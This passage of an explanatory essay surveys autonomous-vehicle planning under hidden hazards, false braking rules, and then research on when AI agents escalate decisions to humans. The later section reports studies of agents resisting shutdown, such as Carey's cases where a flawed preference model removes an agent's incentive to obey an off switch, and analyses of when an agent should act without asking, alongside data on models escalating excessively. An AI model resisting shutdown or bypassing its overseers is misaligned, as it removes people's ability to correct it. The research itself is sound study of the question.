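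The basic planner's 100 percent collision rate follows almost by definition, because it drives much like the reference car, and an encounter counts as Anticipatory only if the reference car has no escape. The contrast with 6.5 percent in the other group is still useful, because it shows that the same ordinary reactions that avoided nearly every pedestrian there avoided none in the Anticipatory group.

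Both cautious versions collided far less, but much of their apparent safety came from missing the encounter with the pedestrian. Ma and colleagues also counted safe responses, which excluded runs where the car arrived too late for the encounter or never got close enough to set the pedestrian moving. By this stricter measure, the slow version succeeded in only 6.1 percent of the Anticipatory pedestrian tests and the occlusion-aware version in 9.9 percent. On a real street, a late car may meet a different pedestrian.

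Slowing only near possible hiding places had mixed results compared with driving slowly everywhere. With hidden vehicles, the occlusion-aware version covered 49.3 m in four seconds, compared with 36.7 m for the slow version, and responded safely in 35.7 percent of tests, compared with 19.9 percent, but it had slightly more collisions. With pedestrians, it drove more slowly than the slow version but hit more of them.

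### Crashes that better reactions would have prevented

Some crashes with hidden road users result from poor reactions as well as blocked views. In a separate set of 515 tests, Ma and colleagues picked out the 56 in which PDM-Closed collided when obstacles blocked its view but avoided the hazard when they made the obstacles transparent. In 35 of the 56, a safe response was still available after the hazard appeared, so the planner would not have needed the earlier view if it had reacted well.

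Of the 484 Reactive encounters in the main tests, 85 percent were still avoidable if the planner started responding 0.3 seconds late, and 78 percent if it started half a second late. Improving a planner's reactions is therefore still worthwhile, especially for a planner like LatentDriver, which hit 70 percent of the pedestrians it could have avoided.

Detecting a hazard earlier helps only if the planner uses the information. With transparent obstacles, the basic planner's collision rate in the Anticipatory pedestrian tests fell from 100 to 7.2 percent, while PDM-Closed still collided in 53.5 percent of them. LatentDriver's rate didn't change. Ma and colleagues think this is because LatentDriver takes in only road users within an 80 by 20 m area around the car, so a hazard could be visible but missing from the network's input.

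The researchers also varied how long the hazard was visible before the collision. Increasing this time from one second to three reduced PDM-Closed's collision rate with cyclists from 59.1 to 5.5 percent, but LatentDriver's rose from 66 to 82 percent. In the one-second tests, LatentDriver had sometimes avoided the cyclist by getting past first, which would look like a good reaction if only collisions were counted. The comparison is imperfect because a hazard that appears later also has to move faster to arrive on time.

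### Training planners to respond and to slow early

OnCue saves the safe responses it finds, so Ma and colleagues used them as training examples. They trained LatentDriver further on an equal mixture of these examples and ordinary recorded driving, and compared it with a version trained for just as long on the recordings alone.

| Measure | Recordings only | Recordings and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
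| Collisions with the hazard, Reactive tests | 78.4% | 23.7% |
| Safe responses, Reactive tests | 6.5% | 37.8% |
| Late, or never met the hazard, Reactive tests | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| At-fault contact with other road users, all tests | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Distance in 8 s with no hazard, all tests | 71.1 m | 58.4 m |

Collisions fell by 54.8 points, but the car also covered 12.7 m less in eight seconds when there was nothing to avoid. To measure how much of the improvement came from slower driving, the researchers scaled down the other version's movements until it covered the same distance. This alone achieved 57 percent of the reduction in collisions, although it rarely produced a safe response. The demonstrations therefore improved the planner's reactions as well as slowing it down.

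In recorded traffic with no inserted hazard, the trained planner often slowed or stopped, and cars behind ran into it because recorded cars can't react to what it does. The rate of contact with the road users under study rose from 3.4 to 23.4 percent. When the following cars could brake, the rate fell to 4.1 percent, or 6.1 percent if they detected the slowdown a second late.

Some of the hesitation came from the choice of demonstrations. In many of them the obstacles were transparent, so the planner saw the hazard early and learned to respond sooner. Some of these demonstrations came from Anticipatory encounters. Using only the demonstrations with a blocked view raised the distance travelled in eight seconds to 65.1 m and shrank the reduction in collisions by only 3.2 points. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the transparent view, the earlier response and the Anticipatory encounters,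 so the cause of the extra hesitation is unclear. In the demonstrations with a blocked view, the car responds only after the hazard appears, so the planner can learn from them how to react to a hazard but not how to anticipate one.

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to teach anticipation, mainly to vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and instructions and produce a planned path. They reconstructed real street scenes in 3D, inserted a parked vehicle, and had a pedestrian emerge from behind it between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds before a collision. A rule-based driver demonstrated the right response, slowing before it reached the vehicle and braking again if a pedestrian came out. After each round of training, the researchers generated more examples of situations where the model still failed.

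Each scene with a pedestrian had a twin without one, where the demonstrating driver slowed for the parked vehicle and then carried on. After five rounds, the share of test scenes with no predicted collision rose from 26 to 58 percent for one model and from 39 to 77 percent for the other. In the twin scenes, neither model braked unnecessarily more than 1.3 percent of the time. Because the demonstrating driver also slowed in those scenes, this figure probably doesn't count early slowing as unnecessary.

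The twins were essential to the training. Without them, the collision-free share reached 94 percent, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. This version would have ranked best in a test that included only scenes with a pedestrian.

Both models learned to slow before the parked vehicle, but their braking after the pedestrian appeared remained weak. The Waymo car in Santa Monica, by contrast, braked well once the pedestrian appeared but had not slowed beforehand. In a trial on a full-size vehicle, the better model passed safely in four runs out of five, compared with one in five before training. Five runs are too few to measure the improvement, but they suggest that early slowing learned in reconstructed scenes can carry over to a real car.

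## What early slowing costs, and how other road users respond

On real streets, nearly every parked vehicle has nobody behind it, like the twins in Luo and colleagues' training scenes, so a car that slows for all of them usually slows needlessly. How much this matters depends on how hard the car brakes and how the people around it react.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector recognizes 99 percent of the children who are about to run out from behind a van, and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of the vans with nobody behind them. If a child runs out from behind one van in a thousand, 100,000 vans hide 100 children. The detector recognizes 99 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are real.

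For a hazard with probability p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

With d at 99 percent, this gives:

| How often the hazard is real | Real alarms, f = 1% | Real alarms, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

If the hazard occurs at one van in a thousand, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 9,000 for nine in ten alarms to be real.

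Emergency braking systems are even more prone to false alarms because they decide continuously whether to brake. A car that covers 12,000 miles a year at an average of 30 mph is on the road for 1.44 million seconds. If its system makes one decision a second and brakes wrongly once in a million decisions, it will brake needlessly about 1.4 times a year. If the car meets a real emergency once in ten years, about 14 of every 15 interventions will be false.

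A threshold can be right even when a large share of the alarms it triggers are false. At the 1 percent threshold calculated earlier, the car should accept up to 99 false alarms for each real one. But that threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and a mild slowdown does much less harm than a hard stop.

Early alarms usually rest on weaker evidence than late ones. Suppose one car reacts early, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, by slowing from 11 to 7 m/s. Another reacts late, with a rate of 1 percent, by stopping at 7 m/s² and then accelerating again at 2 m/s². Over 100,000 harmless vans, their false alarms add up as follows:

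| | Early and mild | Late and hard |
|---|---|---|
| Needless interventions | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Delay from each | 2.1 s | 3.5 s |
| Total delay | 5.8 hours | 1.0 hour |

The late policy saves 4.8 hours. If one hard stop in a thousand causes the driver behind to hit the car, the policy also causes one crash, and most people would gladly accept 4.8 hours of delay, spread over 10,000 slowdowns, to avoid that. If only one hard stop in 100,000 causes a crash, avoiding each crash takes 480 hours of delay, and the choice is harder.

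### The car behind

The danger of a false alarm depends mostly on how abruptly the car brakes. Suppose the car and the one behind it are both travelling at 11 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 7 m/s². If the car in front brakes to a stop at 7 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of at least 16.5 m to avoid a collision. With a gap of 11 m, or one second, they hit the car in front at 8.8 m/s. If the car in front brakes at 2 m/s² instead, a gap of 3.2 m is enough, even if it stops completely, because the driver behind can brake harder to make up for the delay in reacting.

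Favarò and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Accident Reports Involving Autonomous Vehicles in California*, found that rear-end collisions were the most common type of crash involving automated cars in the early years of testing. Needless braking may not have caused these collisions, since drivers also run into the back of cars waiting at red lights. To find out, researchers would have to compare rear-end collision rates per mile for automated and human-driven cars on the same streets, and check what each automated car was doing just before the impact. Simulations can exaggerate the problem, as they did for Ma and colleagues' slower, retrained planner, because the recorded cars behind it couldn't brake.

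### Phantom braking

NHTSA has investigated needless automatic braking, which drivers often call "phantom braking", in ordinary human-driven cars. The agency began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas in February 2022. In April 2024 it expanded the investigation to about 3 million and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can demand a recall. By then it had received 2,876 complaints (Carrier Management, 2024), along with reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. There were more injury incidents than crashes, so sudden braking may have hurt some people without a collision.

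A second investigation covers 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 reports, about one for every 620 vehicles, three of which involve an alleged crash. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. Many owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or told them it was normal.

By contrast, NHTSA closed its Tesla investigation in July, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

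Alleged crashes made up 1.6 and 0.6 percent of the reports in the two Honda investigations. The share of all needless activations that end in a crash is probably much lower, because a driver whose car brakes for a moment on an empty road has little reason to complain to a regulator. But nobody has published the total number of activations, so we can't tell from these figures whether one needless activation in 1,000 causes a crash or one in 100,000.

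### What the US braking rule allows

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, sets limits on both late braking and unnecessary braking. In its tests, a new car must avoid touching a stopped vehicle from speeds of up to 50 mph without the driver's help, and must also avoid pedestrian dummies. Two other tests check for unnecessary braking. In one, the car drives at 50 mph towards a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 m apart.

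Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a system fails either false-activation test if it adds 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 m/s², to the driver's own braking. Consumer Reports wanted the limit to be zero, because passengers notice braking at 0.25 g and it could confuse the driver. NHTSA replied that smaller amounts are hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash. The agency thus distinguished gentle braking from abrupt braking, and slowing at 2 m/s² counts as gentle. But the limit applies only to peak braking, so a car on a highway could brake at 0.2 g for five seconds and lose 22 mph without reaching it.

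Carmakers objected that avoiding all contact at high speed would force their systems to brake earlier, while the driver might still steer around the obstacle. Honda warned of braking with "significantly reduced recognition reliability". It gave the example of a car parked on the right where the road curves left. The car is briefly straight ahead but never in the way. NHTSA answered that a well-designed system would detect the curve. It had tested six 2023 models, and one avoided contact at least once in every test involving a vehicle ahead.

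NHTSA concedes that its two false-activation tests are only a minimum. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, pointed out that a carmaker could program a vehicle to pass any particular test. The agency can still treat excessive false braking as a safety defect.

The rule also largely prevents carmakers from offering an off switch, with exceptions for police vehicles and for modes such as towing. Pilots could turn their system off to stop nuisance warnings, which most drivers would be unable to do.

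Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but that date will probably change. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move it to September 2031. In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and its risks.

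Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that the carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since that February. NHTSA originally estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

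### The freezing robot

Caution can also stop a robot altogether. Suppose a robot moving through a hall 10 m wide allows for each person to walk in any direction at 1.5 m/s. After three seconds, someone who started in the middle could be anywhere in a circle 9 m across, which leaves half a metre on either side. If a second person closes that gap, the robot finds no path that is safe against every possible movement and stops, although people walk through such halls all the time.

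*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem and argues that predicting people's movements more precisely isn't enough to solve it in a dense crowd. If two people are walking side by side towards a robot in a narrow corridor, even a perfect forecast of where they would go if the robot weren't there will show no gap, because it leaves out how people in corridors all move over a little to get past each other.

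Their planner therefore predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. It starts with a probability distribution over each person's path, then multiplies these distributions by a factor that gets smaller when two paths come close. This makes combinations in which both sides make room more probable, and the robot follows its own path from the most probable combination. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) later tested this approach in 488 runs among real people. Ignoring cooperation made the robot slower, and it behaved unsafely more than three times as often as it did with the best version of the planner.

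The worst-case driving planner that never overtook in Mustafa and colleagues' test was frozen in the same sense. Rhinehart and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contingency planning that could prevent this. A passive planner prepares for whatever the other driver might do, but assumes its own behaviour doesn't affect the driver's choice. An active planner also predicts how the driver will respond to it, so it can switch on a turn signal or edge forward to find out whether the driver will yield.

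Relying on others to make room is dangerous if the planner takes their cooperation for granted, as Rhinehart and colleagues' overconfident planner did.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Once other people's reactions matter, the problem becomes a game. Suppose a car and a pedestrian reach the same point with no crossing or signal. The table shows what each loses, in seconds, with a crash counted as a very long delay:

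| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | car −4, pedestrian −4 | car −3, pedestrian 0 |
| Car goes | car 0, pedestrian −3 | car −1,000, pedestrian −10,000 |

This is a version of the game of chicken, in which each side does better if the other gives way, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. It has two stable outcomes. Either the car yields and the pedestrian crosses, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. In both cases, neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Their combined loss is three seconds in either stable outcome, more if both wait, and far more if both go.

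The pedestrian does better by crossing only if the chance that the car will keep going is below 4 in 10,001, or about one in 2,500. If one human driver in a hundred would fail to stop, the expected loss is 100 seconds from crossing and about four seconds from waiting, so the pedestrian waits. If the car is certain to stop, the pedestrian can walk out.

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians will be able to cross in front of driverless cars with impunity because the cars will avoid risk. City streets might become friendlier to people on foot, but the cars would be slow in urban traffic, which might discourage people from using them. Ten pedestrians who each delay a car by three seconds would add a third to a one-kilometre trip that takes 91 seconds at 11 m/s.

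A car that brakes at the last safe moment also always stops, and pedestrians could learn that too, so slowing early doesn't create this problem. Late braking deters them only by leaving them unsure whether the car has seen them, and frightening people to save time is hard to defend.

The argument also assumes that pedestrians trust the car almost completely. At the values in the table, pedestrians who suspected that its sensors miss one person in a thousand would stay on the curb. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver in a car seat costume to see how people behaved around a seemingly driverless car. Most pedestrians crossed in front of it much as they normally would. But they were encountering such a car for the first time, and people would need time to learn to exploit it.

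*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models an encounter that unfolds over several seconds as a sequential game of chicken. Two road users approach the same point step by step, and at each step both choose whether to go slowly or quickly. In this model, if position is the only signal, the best strategy for each side must include some chance of a collision. This is because if the car is certain to give way at the last step, the pedestrian has no reason to give way at any earlier step, so the car might as well yield at the start.

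The single-step table has a similar solution, in which the pedestrian crosses about once in 250 encounters and the car goes about once in 2,500, so they collide about once in 626,000. No developer could openly program a car to hit people at that rate to preserve its bargaining position. A legal penalty is a better way to change the payoffs. In the table, an expected fine worth more than four seconds would deter a pedestrian from stepping out even if the car was certain to stop.

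### Slowing down as a signal

In that gambling solution, the car and the pedestrian each lose about four seconds on average, mostly because both hesitate. If the car instead makes it clear early that it will yield, it loses only three seconds and the pedestrian loses none. Early slowing can therefore save the car time too, provided the pedestrian actually wants to cross.

The saving can be larger than the figures in the table. Suppose a pedestrian will step out one second after the car begins to brake and needs 2.5 seconds to clear the lane. One car starts braking 40 m away and slows to 7 m/s at 2 m/s². Another holds 11 m/s until the last safe moment and then stops.

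| | Slows from 40 m | Brakes at the last safe moment |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | after 1.0 s | after 3.9 s |
| Pedestrian clears the lane | after 3.5 s | after 6.4 s |
| Car's delay | 1.3 s | 5.5 s |

The first car never has to stop. When the pedestrian clears the lane, the car is still 11.5 m away and could stop within 7 m if they stumbled. The second car stops, waits almost two seconds and has to accelerate from rest.

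This works only if the pedestrian notices the braking. After one second, a car braking at 2 m/s² is 1 m behind where it would otherwise have been, but a car braking at 0.5 m/s² is only 25 cm behind. *Deceleration parameters and their applicability as informal communication signal between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Ackermann et al., 2019) found that people detect stronger braking sooner. A pedestrian would probably have missed the 0.57 m/s² braking that the contingency planner chose at the junction. To make its intention clear to pedestrians, a car may have to brake harder than its plan requires, but still gently enough for the driver behind.

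Slowing is also ambiguous. A car may slow for a parked van, and a pedestrian farther along the street may think the car is letting them cross just as it speeds up again. Slowing becomes a less reliable sign that a car will yield the more often the car slows for doubtful hazards.

### Contingency games

Contingency games combine contingency planning with game theory. The planner prepares for each goal the other person might have and works out how that person would react to the car in each case. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) begins with a pedestrian in the middle of the road who is walking to the right but has just looked back. If the pedestrian keeps going, the car can slow slightly and pass on the left, but if they turn round, it has to brake and pass on the right.

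The car in effect plays against two versions of the pedestrian, one for each intention. It chooses a plan for each version to minimize

Σ over intentions θ of b(θ) × cost(car's plan for θ, pedestrian's path for θ),

where b(θ) is its belief that the pedestrian has intention θ. As in an ordinary contingency plan, the car's actions must be the same in both plans until the branching time. But each version of the pedestrian also minimizes its own cost, given what the car does. The software looks for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which neither the car nor either version of the pedestrian could do better by changing course alone.

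To estimate the branching time, the planner calculates how quickly the pedestrian's intention would become clear if the pedestrian followed each predicted path. It branches once the probability of either intention would reach about 96 percent. If the two paths separate quickly, the branching time is early and the car can drive on with less braking.

Peters and colleagues tested this in simulations of the pedestrian and of a car overtaking on a highway, with 70 starting arrangements for each and five settings for how closely people followed the predicted paths. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed much more often than the others, which each failed in less than 1 percent of runs. The contingency game also had lower costs than a planner that assumed its uncertainty would never clear up. That planner braked hard and sped up only when the other person's intention was certain.

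The advantage depended on a good branching time. A version that always assumed all uncertainty would be resolved by the next step, as QMDP does, performed worse than the version that estimated the time, and a version given the true time performed best. In single plans, costs were especially low when the pedestrian started in the middle of the road. The road would be clear by the time the car arrived whichever way the pedestrian went, but only a planner that assumed it would learn the pedestrian's direction could take advantage of this.

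The simulated people behaved as the planner's model predicted because the researchers generated their movements by solving the same kind of game. Real pedestrians may not follow the equilibrium that the software finds. The game of chicken has two, one in which the car goes and the pedestrian waits, and one in which the pedestrian crosses and the car yields. If the car follows the first and the pedestrian follows the second, both will go, each expecting the other to yield.

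Each additional person multiplies the number of branches, as in ordinary contingency planning. Solving time generally grows with the cube of the size of the plans, so four times as many branches could take about 64 times as long.

The model also leaves out signalling. The branching time is fixed within each plan, so the car doesn't consider edging forward to learn the pedestrian's intention sooner. The car is uncertain what the pedestrian wants, but each simulated pedestrian responds as if they already knew the car's plan, so slowing early can't reassure them.

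## AI agents: when to act and when to hand a decision to a human

A driverless car has to decide for itself, because nobody could answer a question in the two or three seconds before it must brake. An AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, usually has time to ask. Before each action, it can go ahead on its own judgement or escalate the decision to a human. Escalating takes the human's time, while going ahead risks an error that the human would have prevented.

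### The simplest rule

Suppose the agent is right with probability p. If it acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Asking is cheaper when

p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error).

If an error is four times as bad as asking a human, an agent should act only when it is more than 75 percent sure. An agent that is 70 percent sure should ask, because acting would be, on average, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times as bad as asking. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent. This is the same calculation by which the car slowed once the probability of a child passed 1 percent.

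The rule is much older than language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. If a rejection is a fraction t as bad as an error, the system should reject whenever its best guess has a probability below 1 − t. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, places today's work on escalation in this tradition.

The formula assumes the human is always right. If the human is right with probability h, the threshold falls to h − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). For example, if the human is right 90 percent of the time, a threshold of 75 percent falls to 65 percent.

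It also assumes that the agent's estimate of p is calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in the estimate moves the effective threshold by the same amount. An agent that overstates its chances by ten points will act when its true chance is only 65 percent, where the expected loss from acting is 1.4 times the loss from asking.

### What language models do when they can escalate

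DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model received its own answer and chose whether to implement it or escalate the decision to a human.

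Most prompts included an accuracy signal, such as a statement that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied this figure to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. For that threshold to be right, an error would have to be worse than asking a human by the factor in the last column below.

| Model | Threshold | Matching cost ratio |
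|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

If a model's threshold is over 100 percent, the researchers estimate that it would escalate more than half the time even if the signal indicated perfect accuracy. The figures are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to uneven data. None of the thresholds is wrong in itself, since these prompts didn't mention costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its threshold by 38 points without deciding to. Model size didn't predict the threshold.

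The researchers then removed the signal to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often without a signal as it did when told it was 90 percent accurate, they took 90 percent as its self-estimate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition combinations (66 percent). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76 to 97 percent, while their actual accuracy averaged 75 to 80 percent. The method is indirect, because a model might also escalate less without a signal for reasons unrelated to confidence.

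GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80 percent was close to its actual 78 percent, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. A model's confidence also didn't determine how cautious it was. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, yet it was one of the two models most inclined to escalate.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried telling two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and giving them more room to reason. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when the signal was below 75 percent or acted when it was above.

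| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row isn't a fair test of judgement, since the cost ratio wasn't available to the models. The second row is more informative because Qwen had both numbers it needed, yet it hardly improved until it could reason about them at length.

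Training worked better than prompting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on worked answers, each of which involved taking the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and comparing the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on film ratings, which weren't in its training data.

Without the signal, the model's accuracy fell from 100 to about 84 percent. Fine-tuning had taught it to use a probability but not to estimate one, so it still did the arithmetic correctly but with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 percent. That did little harm when errors were treated as 50 times as bad as asking, because the threshold was then 98 percent and any figure in that range led the model to escalate. When errors were treated as four times as bad, the threshold was 75 percent, and the model was right only 48 to 68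 percent of the time.

All eight models are smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, so their thresholds may be a poor guide to how current agents behave. Models within each family differed widely, which is a good reason to measure every new model before relying on it. The tasks were also simple yes-or-no predictions, whereas an agent at work may have dozens of possible actions and no signal.

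### Handing over partway through an answer

Shaikh's method, Bayesian self-escalation, estimates the probability that a model's answer will be correct while the model is still writing it. It hands the task to a stronger model instead of a human, but the decision has the same form. After each token (a word or part of a word), the software updates its estimate using signs of uncertainty, such as how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

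The software learns what the signs mean from past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. This step is essential because a model can be confidently wrong. Under the method's simplest rule, the small model hands over when its chance of success falls below

h − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error) + (cost of finishing ÷ cost of an error),

where h is now the stronger model's chance of being right. The last term is new. Handing over early saves the cost of finishing an answer that will probably be wrong.

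This rule leaves out what the system could learn by waiting, so it hands over too readily. Shaikh simulated a small model that was right 60 percent of the time and a larger one that was right 90 percent of the time. The penalty was 0.15 of an error for handing over and 0.002 for each of 40 tokens. The threshold after the first token was about 83 percent, well above the starting belief of 60 percent, so the small model handed over 62 percent of questions after a single token.

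An optimal-stopping calculation, working backwards from the last token, set the threshold at 2 to 8 percent until the end, when it rose to 75 percent. Waiting for another token had so little downside that it was nearly always worthwhile.

| Policy | Correct | Handed over | Total cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0% | 0.479 |
| Larger model only | 90.1% | 100% | 0.249 |
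| Simple rule | 93.4% | 68% | 0.195 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 40% | 0.151 |

The total includes computing and errors, with each error counted as 1. Shaikh warns against drawing strong conclusions from the combined system's lead over the larger model. The simulation assumes that the larger model does equally well on easy and hard questions, so the small model can answer the easy ones itself with no loss.

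Shaikh also proves that, under the simple rule, the extra loss from using a wrong belief is at most the loss from an error times the average size of the mistake in the belief. A better decision rule therefore can't make up for bad calibration. Another simulation raised the share of the small model's wrong answers that looked like right ones. When that share reached 30 percent, the system handed over 37 percent of questions instead of 47, even though overall accuracy had fallen from 95.2 to 85.7 percent.

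A test on 257 real programming tasks gave more modest results. The small model solved 62.3 percent and the larger one 80.9 percent. There were 43 tasks that neither model solved, so even perfect escalation would have reached 83.3 percent. Handing tasks to the larger model partway through an answer solved 74.7 percent and produced slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone. Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over solved 75 percent, but took 41 percent more tokens than the small model alone.

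Token counts make both methods look more efficient than they are, because each token from the larger model takes several times as much computation as one from the smaller model. The test also used a constant threshold, so it did not test the optimal-stopping schedule. If a human replaced the larger model, a handover would take far more effort relative to generating another token, so it would usually be better to let the agent finish more of its work first.

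### How often a learner must ask

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may have no past answers from which to estimate its chances. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never learns that chance. Its score is the mentor's probability of getting through the whole series safely minus the agent's, so zero is ideal.

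According to their first theorem, if the share of situations in which the agent asks the mentor shrinks towards zero, its score approaches 1 in the worst case. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the right action in one gives no clue to the right action in another. Suppose there are 1,000 regions and the agent asks its mentor only 100 times in a million steps. It never asks in at least 900 of the regions, so it has to guess there and is wrong about 450,000 times. With the proof's constants set to convenient values, each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of only one in 4,000, but over 450,000 wrong guesses the chance of avoiding catastrophe is practically zero.

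The second theorem shows that the agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. Both its score and the share of steps on which it asks then approach zero over time. The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following and occasionally asks at random to update them. It also asks whenever its chosen action is unlike anything the mentor has shown it in a similar situation. This second trigger depends on unfamiliarity, so an overconfident agent would still ask.

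Plaut and colleagues need several assumptions for this guarantee:

- The mentor is always available, follows a fixed policy and is almost always safe. The agent learns only to be about as safe as the mentor.
- The agent knows which class of policies the mentor's behaviour belongs to.
- An action that the mentor considers safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

Whether the last assumption holds for a software agent depends on how the agent measures similarity. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by only one character from one that deletes a customer database.

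The improvement may also be extremely slow. If one number describes each situation, the series must become about 64 times as long to halve the theorem's upper limit on how often the agent asks for help. If ten numbers describe it, the series must become about four trillion times as long. The agent might learn faster in practice, since this is only an upper limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real agent would soon need little supervision.

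### Why an agent would accept being overruled

So far, the agent has been willing to let a human decide. An agent pursuing a fixed goal might not be, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot considering an action worth U to a human, where the robot doesn't know U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative. The expected value of waiting is therefore the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the expected value of acting at once or switching off, and it is higher than both whenever the robot thinks U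 could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through Stuart Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a client. If the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because the client approves 60 percent of the time and those bookings are worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

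The assistant should ask even when it is 90 percent sure, because asking carries no penalty in this game. The escalation formula also gives a threshold of 100 percent when there is no penalty for asking. If asking lowered the payoff by even 1 in the second example, the assistant would do better to book. The result also depends on uncertainty about what the human wants. A robot with no uncertainty about U gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human might choose badly.

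Human error weakens the argument in other cases too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Neth shows that even a small chance of error can change what the assistant should do. If the client's answer is misleading with probability ε, asking in the second hotel example is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. It would still lose nothing by listening if it could then ignore the answer, so the game gives it a stronger reason to listen than to obey.

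*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent with a good model of an imperfectly rational person's preferences can serve that person better than one that follows orders literally. But the agent's model may be bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a programming error in the agent's model of human preferences removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. These are also the cases in which people would be most likely to need the off switch.

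The agent may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with a program for deleting files. The program is made for one of two operating systems, an old one or a new one. Only the assistant knows which system the program is made for, and only the user knows which system is running. All four combinations are equally likely.

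| | Program for old system | Program for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system running | +3 | −5 |
| New system running | −1 | +5 |

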